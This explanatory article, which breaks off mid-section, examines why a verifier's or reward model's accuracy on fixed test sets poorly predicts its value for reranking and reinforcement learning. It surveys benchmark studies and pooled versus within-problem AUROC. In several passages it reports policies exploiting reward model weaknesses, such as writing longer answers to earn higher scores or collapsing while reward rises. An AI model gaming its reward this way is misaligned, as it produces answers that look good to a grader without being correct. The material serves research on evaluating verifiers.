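# Why a verifier's accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicts its usefulness in reranking and reinforcement learning

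## What verifiers are, how they are scored and where they are used

A verifier is a program or model that scores an answer for correctness. Developers of language models use verifiers in two ways. In reranking, a language model produces several answers to a problem, and the verifier's scores determine which one to return. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, the verifier gives each a number called a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that highly rewarded answers become more likely. In both settings, researchers call the answer-producing model the policy.

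Developers usually choose a verifier by testing it on a fixed set of answers that people have marked right or wrong. Its static accuracy is the share of items it judges or ranks correctly. In a number of experiments, the verifier with the higher static accuracy did not pick better answers or train better policies.

### One problem and four answers

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school maths problems. In one of them, Tim replaces a $60 cable package with three streaming services, and the task is to work out how much he saves. Netflix costs $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The pair therefore costs $16 and all three cost $26, so he saves $34.

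Suppose a policy produces four answers. Two reach the correct total of $34. One reaches $42 by overlooking the word "each" and pricing the pair at $8, and the last reaches $30 by leaving out the discount. The $42 answer is a real example from *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), in which a trained verifier scored it 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other three answers are illustrative, as are their scores of 0.90 and 0.60 for the correct answers and 0.20 for the $30 answer.

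The reference grader is the trusted person or procedure that decides which answers are correct. For maths, this usually means comparing an answer with a known final result. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right result by flawed reasoning. Whether to count such solutions as correct is a choice, and Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that a verifier that accepts one makes an error only if the standard requires sound reasoning.

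### Kinds of verifier

The simplest verifiers are rule-based answer checkers. A checker extracts the final result from an answer and compares it with the reference answer using string rules, numeric tolerance or symbolic algebra. Test suites serve the same purpose for code. Checkers are fast, but they can reject a correct answer because of how it is written. For example, a string comparison may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of mathematically equivalent rewrites of the reference answer.

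Learned verifiers can work without a reference answer, which matters for reranking because a user who already had the answer would not need the policy. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a language model to output the probability that a solution is correct. Verifiers of this kind, including the one that gave the $42 answer a score of 0.999, return a score without explaining it.

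Other learned verifiers write out their reasoning before giving a score. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained checks the solution step by step, then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it is correct. Its score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 separately written checks. For the $42 answer, the model identified the missing "each" in its written check, and the score was 0.0015. The drawback is the amount of computation needed. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured this on problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*. Scoring 32 answers with a small score-only verifier took 2% of the computation used to produce them. Writing one check per answer with a larger reasoning verifier took over 50% more computation than producing the answers.

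Preference reward models are close relatives. A reward model learns from pairs of responses in which an annotator preferred one to the other. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that response 1 beats response 2 at

e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Adding the same constant to both scores cancels out, so training fixes only the differences between responses to one prompt. A score of 3 means nothing by itself, and there is no natural threshold for acceptance. The labels are also softer than right and wrong. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on accuracy for several older preference sets at 60 to 70%, because annotators disagree with one another.

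Much of the evidence on static accuracy comes from reward models and applies only partly to correctness verifiers. Both rank responses to the same prompt and feed the same training algorithms, so findings about ranking and the size of reward differences should transfer fairly well. Findings that depend on taste, tone or annotator disagreement should not. A correctness verifier has a definite target, often has a reference answer, and often returns only 0 or 1. Its rewards can still be wrong. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, observe that maths rewards usually ignore the intermediate steps and can be based on a misread answer, and that unit tests are always incomplete. Reward models and correctness verifiers also overlap in practice. For example, Montgomery and colleagues trained their correctness verifier with the Bradley–Terry method, on pairs of one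 right and one wrong answer.

### The static measures

Suppose a test set holds 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and a verifier accepts every answer that it scores above 0.5.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Rejected | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, here (90 + 80) / 200, or 85%. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, here 90%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 20%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 90 / 110, or about 82%. Youden's J is TPR minus FPR, here 0.70. A J of zero means the verdict carries no information about correctness. Unlike accuracy and precision, TPR and FPR do not depend on the proportion of correct answers in the test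 set, because each uses a single column of the table.

AUROC and pairwise accuracy need no threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random correct answer scores above a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. Pairwise accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which the better answer scores higher. Both answers in a pair normally respond to the same prompt, whereas AUROC can pool answers to different problems. The cable problem has four pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Both $34 answers score above the $30 one and below the $42 one, so pairwise accuracy is 50%, the same as chance. With a threshold of 0.5, the same scores give three right verdicts out of four, an accuracy of 75%.

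Published benchmarks use both forms. In RewardBench, each item is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. The reward model is correct if it scores the chosen one higher, so guessing gets 50%. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has the verifier judge a single answer, given the reference answer. Its main set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and at least two people checked every label. The rule-based checker math-verify was right on 67% of the answers, and gpt-oss-120b, a language model prompted to act as a judge, was right on 96%.

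Accuracy on a fixed test set became the usual measure mostly because the alternative is so expensive. The gold standard, according to Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, is to train a policy with the reward model and then test the policy, but they call this prohibitively expensive. Testing on a fixed set needs no training run, and anyone can repeat the test and compare the result with last year's. For reward models, Shang and colleagues add that ranking accuracy requires only preference labels from annotators, not the true reward, which nobody can write down. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) describes accuracy on a fixed preference set as common practice, but says its power to predict performance still needed validation.

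### Reranking

Reranking starts with n answers to one problem. The verifier scores each, and a selection rule turns the scores into a single result.

Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. Cobbe and colleagues did this with 100 answers per problem. On the cable problem, best-of-4 returns the wrong answer, $42.

Rejection sampling draws answers one at a time and stops at the first one the verifier accepts. With a threshold of 0.5, the cable verifier would accept either of the two $34 answers or the $42 answer, whichever came first.

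Score-weighted voting groups the answers by final result, adds up the scores in each group, and returns the result with the highest total. Here that is $34, with 0.90 + 0.60 = 1.50, against 0.999 for $42 and 0.20 for $30. Plain majority voting, also known as self-consistency, returns the most common result and uses no verifier.

The rule for selecting an answer can matter as much as the verifier. Montgomery and colleagues drew 32 answers to each AIME 2025 problem from one policy. A single answer was correct 51.9% of the time. Choosing the answer their verifier scored highest (best-of-32) raised accuracy to 60.8%, but plain voting, which uses no verifier, reached 66.6%. Weighting the votes by the same verifier's scores raised accuracy further, to 68.8%.

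### Reinforcement learning

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a common way to train on a verifier's scores. For each problem the current policy samples a group of answers, 64 in the original work. The verifier gives each answer a reward r_i. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer,

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

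and updates the policy so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain by moving the policy, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy. The updated policy then samples new answers, and the cycle repeats.

For the cable problem the advantages come out as follows, with three different sources of reward.

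| Answer | Verifier's score | Advantage, raw scores | Advantage, accept (1) or reject (0) at 0.5 | Advantage, reference grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $34 (correct) | 0.90 | +0.72 | +0.58 | +1.00 |
| $34 (correct) | 0.60 | −0.24 | +0.58 | +1.00 |
| $42 (wrong) | 0.999 | +1.04 | +0.58 | −1.00 |
| $30 (wrong) | 0.20 | −1.53 | −1.73 | −1.00 |

With raw scores, the update favours the $42 answer most and makes one of the correct answers less likely. With accept-or-reject rewards, the $42 answer counts the same as the two correct ones. If all four answers received the same reward, every difference from the mean would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the problem. Gupta and Joshi note that some variants of GRPO filter out such groups.

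Training and reranking therefore both choose among answers to the same problem, while a test set need not contain several answers to each problem. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the GRPO advantage as depending entirely on how an answer compares with others from the same prompt. Subtracting 0.2 from all four cable scores changes neither the answer best-of-4 picks nor the raw-score advantages, but it lowers accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 from 75% to 50%, because the lower-scoring $34 answer falls below the threshold. Rejection sampling and accept-or-reject rewards do depend on the threshold, but even there a verdict affects only the problem at hand.

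On many problems, the sampled answers are also all right or all wrong, so the verifier's choice can't change whether the final answer is correct. In *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026), only 488 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems had both a right and a wrong answer among four samples. The researchers computed pairwise accuracy within each of those problems and then averaged the results, which is closer to what best-of-n requires than a single pooled figure.

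### Lift and recovery

Two quantities measure what a verifier contributes to reranking. Lift is the gain in true correctness over picking one of the samples at random. Recovery is lift as a share of the largest lift available from those samples:

recovery = (selected − random) / (perfect selection − random).

Perfect selection returns a correct answer whenever the samples include one. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) proves that no selection rule can beat it, because on every problem the selected answer is never better than the best answer in the pool. A stronger verifier can bring selection closer to this limit, but only better samples can raise it. On the cable problem, a random pick is right half the time and best-of-4 is wrong, so lift is −50 percentage points and recovery is −100%.

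*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports recovery on command-line tasks. Several verifiers chose among the same 32 attempts by a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. On one benchmark, a random attempt succeeded 42.0% of the time and perfect selection 85.0%. With the larger model GLM-5.2 as the verifier, the success rate was 64.6%, a lift of 22.6 points and a recovery of 53%. When Qwen3.5-9B judged its own attempts, the rate was 54.2%, a lift of 12.2 points and a recovery of 28%. On a harder benchmark, GLM-5.2 had almost the same lift, 22.4 points, but a recovery of 65%, because the largest possible lift was smaller there. Lift measures how much a verifier helps on a given task, while recovery is a fairer basis for comparing verifiers across tasks.

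The lift from score-weighted voting includes the gain from voting itself. In the AIME 2025 experiment, score-weighted voting gained 16.9 points over a random pick, but plain voting gained 14.7, so the verifier's scores added 2.2.

*Sampling headroom is not selection gain* (2026), a study of video models, assumes that scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution within each pool of candidates, with correlation ρ. Under this assumption, best-of-n recovers exactly the fraction ρ of the available gain, regardless of the number of candidates. The result is only a guide for maths or code, where answers are right or wrong and their quality is therefore not normally distributed. Because ρ is the correlation across answers to a single problem, a benchmark that pools verdicts over many problems does not measure it directly.

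In reinforcement learning, the corresponding outcome is the trained policy's true correctness, which the reference grader measures on problems outside the training set. Someone choosing between two verifiers therefore needs to know when the one with higher static accuracy will also give more lift in reranking or a better trained policy.

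## How well benchmark accuracy has predicted results after optimization

To test whether static accuracy predicts usefulness, researchers measure the accuracy of a set of reward models on a benchmark, use each model to select answers or train a policy, and compare the two sets of results. They usually report Pearson's correlation, r, which is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Its square, r², is the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear fit to the other accounts for.

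These experiments used preference reward models, not maths answer checkers, though some measured results on maths problems. The correlations range from below zero to about 0.9 and are generally higher for best-of-n than for training.

### The experiments of 2024

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that the most accurate reward models did not produce the best policies. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a preference reward model supplies the reward.) They trained three sizes of T5, an older family of small language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which resembles GRPO but estimates the expected reward with a second trained model instead of averaging the rewards of a group of samples.

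Chen and colleagues trained separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, for between 2 and 5,730 steps. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. On all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggested that policies overfit to the most accurate reward models. They also noticed that on two of the tasks, the reward model that produced the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) identifies this variability as a factor separate from accuracy.

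The evidence for a paradox is fairly thin. Three other reward models scored the finished policies, and their own accuracies were 70%, 78% and 71%, barely above that of the best reward model tested. The result is also a peak on a plot of performance against accuracy and training steps, rather than a correlation. When results are noisy, the highest point can easily fall in the middle by chance, because there are more intermediate settings than extreme ones.

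*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* describes a more systematic test. The researchers made ten reward models from the same base model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by reversing a different share of the preference labels in each one's training data. Each of the ten then took a turn as the reference grader, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, the researchers optimized a policy against the substitute and measured

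The ratio is the change in the grader's score from the start after optimizing the substitute, divided by the change in the grader's score from the start after optimizing the grader itself.

A value of 1 means that using the substitute lost nothing. Accuracy on RewardBench, measured against the grader's preferences, correlated with this ratio at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. The researchers called the relationship weak, which is a harsh description of correlations this large. They were mainly concerned that reward models with nearly the same accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. They also ran PPO without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, so the policy had more room to exploit errors than it would in most training runs.

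The correlation between accuracy and results after optimization depended on how accuracy was measured, sometimes heavily. All figures here are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings rather than raw values. Accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on maths prompts, but only 0.15 with PPO results on the same prompts. Replacing test prompts with reworded versions left the best-of-n correlation mostly intact but steadily weakened the PPO correlation. Testing on responses sampled from the policy itself gave no consistent improvement. Ranking five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO, but these gains were smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Expected calibration error, which measures how far stated probabilities depart from observed frequencies, had almost no relationship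 with the results.

The same work includes a calculation of what accuracy ought to imply in a simple case. Suppose that a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with variances σ_r² and σ². When selection or training raises the score, the expected share of the gain that is real is

σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²).

Pairwise accuracy depends on the same ratio of variances, so in this case it determines how much of the gain is real. If the noise has the same variance as the true reward, accuracy is 75% and half of any gain is real. The best-of-n experiments did not follow this relationship closely. With one reward model as the grader, harder selection against the others caused almost no decline in true reward. With a different grader, true reward eventually fell for nearly all of them, even at similar levels of accuracy. The errors of these reward models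 therefore included something besides independent noise, which cannot be identified from accuracy.

Frick and colleagues used human votes to compare policies trained with nine popular, high-scoring reward models. Each reward model scored 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The top-scoring response became the preferred example, and another response, at a randomly drawn rank, became the rejected one. The researchers then trained one copy of the policy on each reward model's pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of pairs and does not sample new responses during training. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained policies' answers.

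Of the metrics Frick and colleagues compared, plain accuracy on a large set of human preferences best predicted those votes, with a correlation of 0.77. Metrics of how well a reward model ranked 20 language models overall had almost no predictive power. Accuracy on RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. A reward model's results in its weaker domains predicted the votes better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggested that a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain during training. That is plausible, but a rise from 0.77 to 0.80 across nine reward models is too small to support it by itself. DPO also gives the policy little opportunity to find new weaknesses, because the responses are fixed in advance. Frick and colleagues caution that PPO might have different requirements.

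### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed comparison of reranking and training. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In most domains the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Most of the prompts came from real conversations and did not appear in other published tests. Many older benchmarks reuse prompts from the tests later used to evaluate the policy, which can inflate the correlation between benchmark accuracy and the policy's results.

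For best-of-n, the researchers tested 113 reward models with one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. The policy generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests, including the maths sets GSM8K and MATH, a coding test and a test of factual recall. Each reward model then selected the response it scored highest. Average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with average best-of-16 performance. Scores in the benchmark's maths domain predicted results on maths and coding especially well. Correlations were lower for the factual recall test and for a test of instruction following, but results on those two tests also correlated little with results on the others.

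The training experiment used PPO to train the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 across nine tests. For reference, Tulu 3 8B DPO averaged 60.3. It is a version of the policy trained with DPO on preference data that most of the reward models also used.

Nine of the 17 reward models were reasonably good and had the same base model and training prompts as the policy. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies trained with them all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score, 55.5. The reward models with the lowest and highest benchmark scores produced policies that averaged 60.2 and 59.8, respectively.

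The researchers deliberately trained three more reward models on reversed preferences. These scored 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1 on the benchmark, and the policies trained with them averaged 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. Compared with no training, the first helped slightly, the second made no real difference, and the third did serious damage, as one would expect from a reward model that prefers the wrong response far more often than chance. The benchmark therefore identified bad reward models, but it did not distinguish between those that scored above about 50.

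The remaining five did not match the policy. Three were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model. Different developers made these two models from the same original Llama model. The other two had a Tulu base but were trained only on a different collection of preference data, so their training prompts differed from those in the PPO run. All five scored well on the benchmark, from 65.8 to 72.6, but the policies trained with them averaged 54.5 to 58.5, lower than those trained with any of the nine matched ones.

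The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, was built on Llama Instruct. In best-of-16 reranking, it gave the best result of the 17 reward models, an average of 56.4. But when it was used for PPO, the resulting policy averaged 54.5, which was nearly the worst PPO result and less than half a point above the score before training.

The poor PPO results persisted when Malik and colleagues changed the strength of the drift penalty, and other benchmarks didn't predict them either. The cause is less clear. Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to rank responses from their own base model, or from its relatives, somewhat higher than other reward models do. A reward model with a different base may therefore push the policy towards a style that isn't the policy's own. But every PPO run started from a Tulu policy, so the experiment can't rule out that the Llama-based reward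 models would have trained any policy badly, including a Llama one. Either way, Malik and colleagues advise developers who want to run PPO to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading that reward model.

### The benchmark matters as well as the metric

Accuracy is always measured on a particular set of items. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench into other languages, with their own benchmark, CARB, which covers ten cultures and asks the reward model to pick the most culturally appropriate of four responses. They used the same reward models and trained policies for both benchmarks. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT by GRPO with each of 17 reward models, then gave the policies three multilingual tests of cultural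 knowledge.

Accuracy on M-RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the results (r² below 0.1), while accuracy on CARB explained more than 60% (r² above 0.6). Best-of-16 with 20 reward models showed the same contrast. If M-RewardBench had been the only benchmark, the experiment would have looked like strong evidence that accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicts results after optimization.

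The contrast is large, but the comparison favoured CARB because the downstream tests measured cultural knowledge, which CARB covers and M-RewardBench largely does not. GPT-4o also helped to write CARB's prompts and graded two of the three downstream tests, so its preferences may have influenced both the CARB scores and the downstream results. The result does show that a benchmark can be uninformative because it tests the wrong skills, even when accuracy is a good metric. *Personalized RewardBench*, a 2026 benchmark of how well reward models follow individual users' preferences, similarly reports that it correlates better with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks do.

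Even when a benchmark is relevant, reward models with nearly equal scores on it can produce policies that perform very differently. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two reward models that write out a justification before choosing the better response. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B scored 74.7% and 74.1% on one benchmark, 88.5% and 87.9% on a second, and 65.1% and 65.2% on a third. The researchers used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy under the same settings. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's performance kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. On the first benchmark, another language model compared the two reward models' justifications with reference ones and judged the reasoning unsound in 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

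Response length can cause a similar failure. When *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a family of reasoning models, was trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to earn higher scores by writing longer answers. A 72-billion-parameter reward model kept lengths much more stable and gave better results. The developers concluded that higher RewardBench scores did not necessarily lead to better policies, and that a reward model's susceptibility to this kind of exploitation mattered more.

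Another remedy keeps the benchmark but changes how it counts errors. Shang and colleagues adjusted ranking accuracy to reflect how much harm each mistake is expected to do during training. The adjusted versions usually correlated better with the trained policy's performance across policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, though some correlations were still weak.

The main experiments compare as follows.

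| Study | Reward models | Policy | Method | Relationship with benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Range of accuracies for each of three tasks | T5, three sizes | PPO | Best policies at middling accuracy |
| *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* | 10, forming 90 pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Best-of-n; PPO | r = 0.75; r = 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DPO | r = 0.77 on their human preference set; negative on RewardBench |
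| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Best-of-16 | r = 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | PPO | Separates bad from decent, not decent from good |
| Zhang and colleagues | 17 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | GRPO | r² above 0.6 on CARB; below 0.1 on M-RewardBench |

### What can distort these correlations

The disagreement comes partly from which reward models each group included. Malik and colleagues published the scores of all 17 reward models, so readers can calculate the correlation for different subsets.

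| Reward models included | Number | r with best-of-16 | r with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched and reasonably good | 9 | 0.71 | −0.26 |
| The same, plus the three bad ones | 12 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Matched and reasonably good, plus the five mismatched | 14 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| All | 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

The correlation between benchmark accuracy and PPO results can be strongly positive, close to zero or strongly negative depending on which reward models are included, even when the benchmark, policy and training method stay the same. Adding three reward models that nobody would use turns a weak negative correlation into a strong positive one. The correlation of −0.72 arises because the mismatched reward models have high benchmark scores and poor PPO results. It reflects the difference between these models and the others, and doesn't mean that greater accuracy does harm.

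A narrow range of accuracy weakens a correlation even when the underlying relationship stays the same. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, and the chosen models have only a fraction u of the original spread in accuracy, the correlation falls from r to

u·r / √(1 − r² + u²·r²).

With a third of the spread in benchmark scores, a correlation of 0.87 falls to 0.51. Developers usually face this narrower spread because they are choosing among good candidates. Frick and colleagues deliberately picked strong reward models for that reason, so their correlation of 0.77 is more impressive than the same figure from a wide range of models. A wide range also hides differences between benchmarks. Across the 17 reward models in the PPO experiment, scores on RewardBench 2 and four other benchmark measures correlated with one another at 0.89 or above, mostly because the bad models scored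 low on every benchmark.

Small samples make these correlations imprecise. For a correlation of 0.77 across nine reward models, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. For 17 models, it runs from about 0.46 to 0.91. A single reward model can also change the result substantially. Among the nine matched models in the table, dropping the lowest scorer cuts the best-of-16 correlation from 0.71 to 0.35. The 90 pairs in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* are not independent, since each of the ten reward models appears in 18 of them. When researchers compare many metrics over many domains, as Frick and colleagues did, the highest correlation tends to overstate how well that metric would do on new reward models.

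Noise in the outcomes can also lower the measured correlation, since repeating a training run with a different random seed gives a somewhat different policy. If half the variance in results comes from this noise, even a perfect predictor would show a correlation of only about 0.71. The nine matched PPO results have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so seed noise of that size could explain all the differences between them. In that case, the correlation of −0.26 would show only that the reward models' effects were too similar for the experiment to separate. In the DPO experiment, the Arena scores have margins of error of about 10 points and span a range of 44, so voting noise was fairly small. Those margins don't include training noise, because each reward model was used to train only one policy.

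The outcome also depends on how much researchers tune each run. For PPO, Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint over a variety of settings. This is sensible for a developer who can monitor training against a trusted test, but it narrows the differences between reward models, because a policy that improves and later collapses is scored at its peak. A developer who trains for a fixed number of steps without such a test would see larger differences and might rank the reward models differently.

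The choice of policy has a similar effect on best-of-n. Malik and colleagues found stronger policies unsuitable for their experiment because more of the 16 responses were correct, so the choice among them made less difference. Even the downstream tests stopped correlating with one another. The correlation of 0.87 was therefore measured with a policy that often gave both right and wrong answers to the same problem.

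## Ranking answers to one problem versus classifying answers across problems

When a policy gives both right and wrong answers to a problem, a verifier helps by scoring the right ones higher. Static accuracy also depends on how well the verifier can tell problems the policy usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong. A test set that pools answers to many problems combines both abilities in one number, but only the first produces lift.

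### A verifier with 90% accuracy and no lift

Suppose that half the problems are easy and half are hard. The policy answers easy problems correctly 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time. Verifier A's verdict depends only on the problem. It accepts every answer to an easy problem and rejects every answer to a hard one.

A correctly classifies the 90% of answers to easy problems that are correct and the 90% of answers to hard problems that are wrong, so its accuracy is 90%. The pooled AUROC is the probability that a correct answer drawn at random from the whole set scores higher than a wrong one, with ties counted as half. The correct answer comes from an easy problem 90% of the time, and the wrong answer comes from a hard problem 90% of the time. The correct answer therefore scores higher in 81% of draws, the two tie in 18%, and the wrong answer scores higher in 1%, which gives a pooled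 AUROC of 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

Within any one problem, however, all the answers have the same score. Every pair is a tie, so the within-problem AUROC is 0.5. Best-of-n picks among them at random, so its lift is zero for every n. Every GRPO advantage is also zero, so the scores provide no training signal for the policy.

Verifier B accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so its accuracy is 80%. These rates are the same on easy and hard problems, and its errors are independent. Best-of-4 with B picks at random among the answers B accepts, or among all four if B accepts none. This raises the share of problems answered correctly from 50% to 59.8%, while perfect selection would raise it to 67.2%.

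| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Pooled AUROC | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Within-problem AUROC | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Best-of-4 lift | 0 points | 9.8 points |
| Best-of-4 recovery | 0% | 57% |

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) constructs the same case as verifier A with only two questions and ten answers to each. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) relates the problem to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group can disappear or reverse when the groups are combined. Pooling can reverse the order of two methods, as it does with A and B.

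### Splitting a pooled score into two parts

AUROC compares pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, divides these pairs into those that share a problem and those that do not:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC,

where λ is the share of pairs whose two answers belong to the same problem. In the two-question example, 18 of the 100 pairs do. With 1,000 problems in the same proportions and ten answers to each, only 9,000 of 25 million pairs do, which makes λ 0.036%. If the within-problem AUROC then rose from 0.5 to a perfect 1 and the other comparisons stayed the same, the pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.0002. With one answer per problem, λ is zero, and the pooled AUROC contains no information about ranking answers to the same problem.

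*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) reports both pooled and within-problem scores for predictors of code correctness. It treats the gap between them as the part of the pooled score that comes from ranking problems against one another.

Correlation splits in a similar way. Let S be the verifier's score, O the reference grader's label (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and X the problem. The law of total covariance gives

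Cov(S, O) = Cov(E[S | X], E[O | X]) + E[Cov(S, O | X)].

The between-problem part, Cov(E[S | X], E[O | X]), is large when problems with a high average score also have a high share of correct answers. The within-problem part, E[Cov(S, O | X)], measures how much scores and correctness rise together among answers to the same problem, averaged over problems. Verifier A's total covariance is 0.20, all of it between problems. Verifier B's is 0.15, with 0.096 between problems and 0.054 within them. The overall correlation between score and correctness is 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, so correlation also ranks A higher, although A gives no lift.

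Some test sets are designed to prevent a verifier from scoring well by judging the question alone. VerifyBench has one right and one wrong answer per question, so a verdict that depended only on the question would be right exactly half the time. Such a verdict would have no advantage on pairwise benchmarks such as RewardBench either. The problem arises when a test set pools a policy's own answers over problems of varying difficulty.

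### Predictors that mostly measure difficulty

Real predictors can come close to verifier A. Bulut rebuilt a published probe, a small classifier that predicts whether an answer will be correct from the language model's internal state after the answer's first four tokens. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, but its AUROC within problems was 0.496, no better than chance. On 192,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1, an estimate of each problem's difficulty reached a pooled AUROC of 0.873 without using the answer's text. Bulut later trained a probe specifically to separate answers to the same problem and found only a small signal, concentrated in three problems.

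Similar results appear for agents, which work on a task over many turns. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a predictor given each task's difficulty but no information about the run had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and a within-task AUROC of exactly 0.5. Predictors given the first few turns of the run scored 0.732 to 0.752 pooled, but only 0.498 to 0.542 within tasks. Those early turns may contain little that separates a run that will fail from one that will succeed, whereas a verifier that reads a finished answer has more information.

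Zhou and colleagues scored whole answers by the policy's certainty, meaning how strongly it favours particular next tokens as it writes. Developers use certainty both to select answers and as a reward, because it needs no separate verifier. Across five models and four ways of calculating it, certainty was always better at identifying questions the model usually answered correctly than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four versions were near chance at the second task. Certainty did comparatively well at both tasks for Gemma 4-E4B, so the weakness varies considerably between models.

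Pooled AUROC and lift can also move in opposite directions. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to score complete answers to maths problems. They then replaced each answer's score with its final result's share of the score-weighted vote. With 16 answers to each problem in the MATH test, this lowered the probe's pooled AUROC from 0.879 to 0.823 but raised best-of-16 accuracy from 73.5% to 74.5%. A likely reason is that shares remove information about difficulty, since the answers to a hard problem can no longer all score low. The gain is small, and the same adjustment lowered best-of-16 accuracy with a larger verifier.

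### Best-of-4 with a language model as the judge

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measures the gap in the most detail. Its main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four responses to each. Two came from the same Llama-3.3-70B policy, one from that model with a different system prompt, and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored each response on its own, from 0 to 100, and quality scores released with the responses served as the reference.

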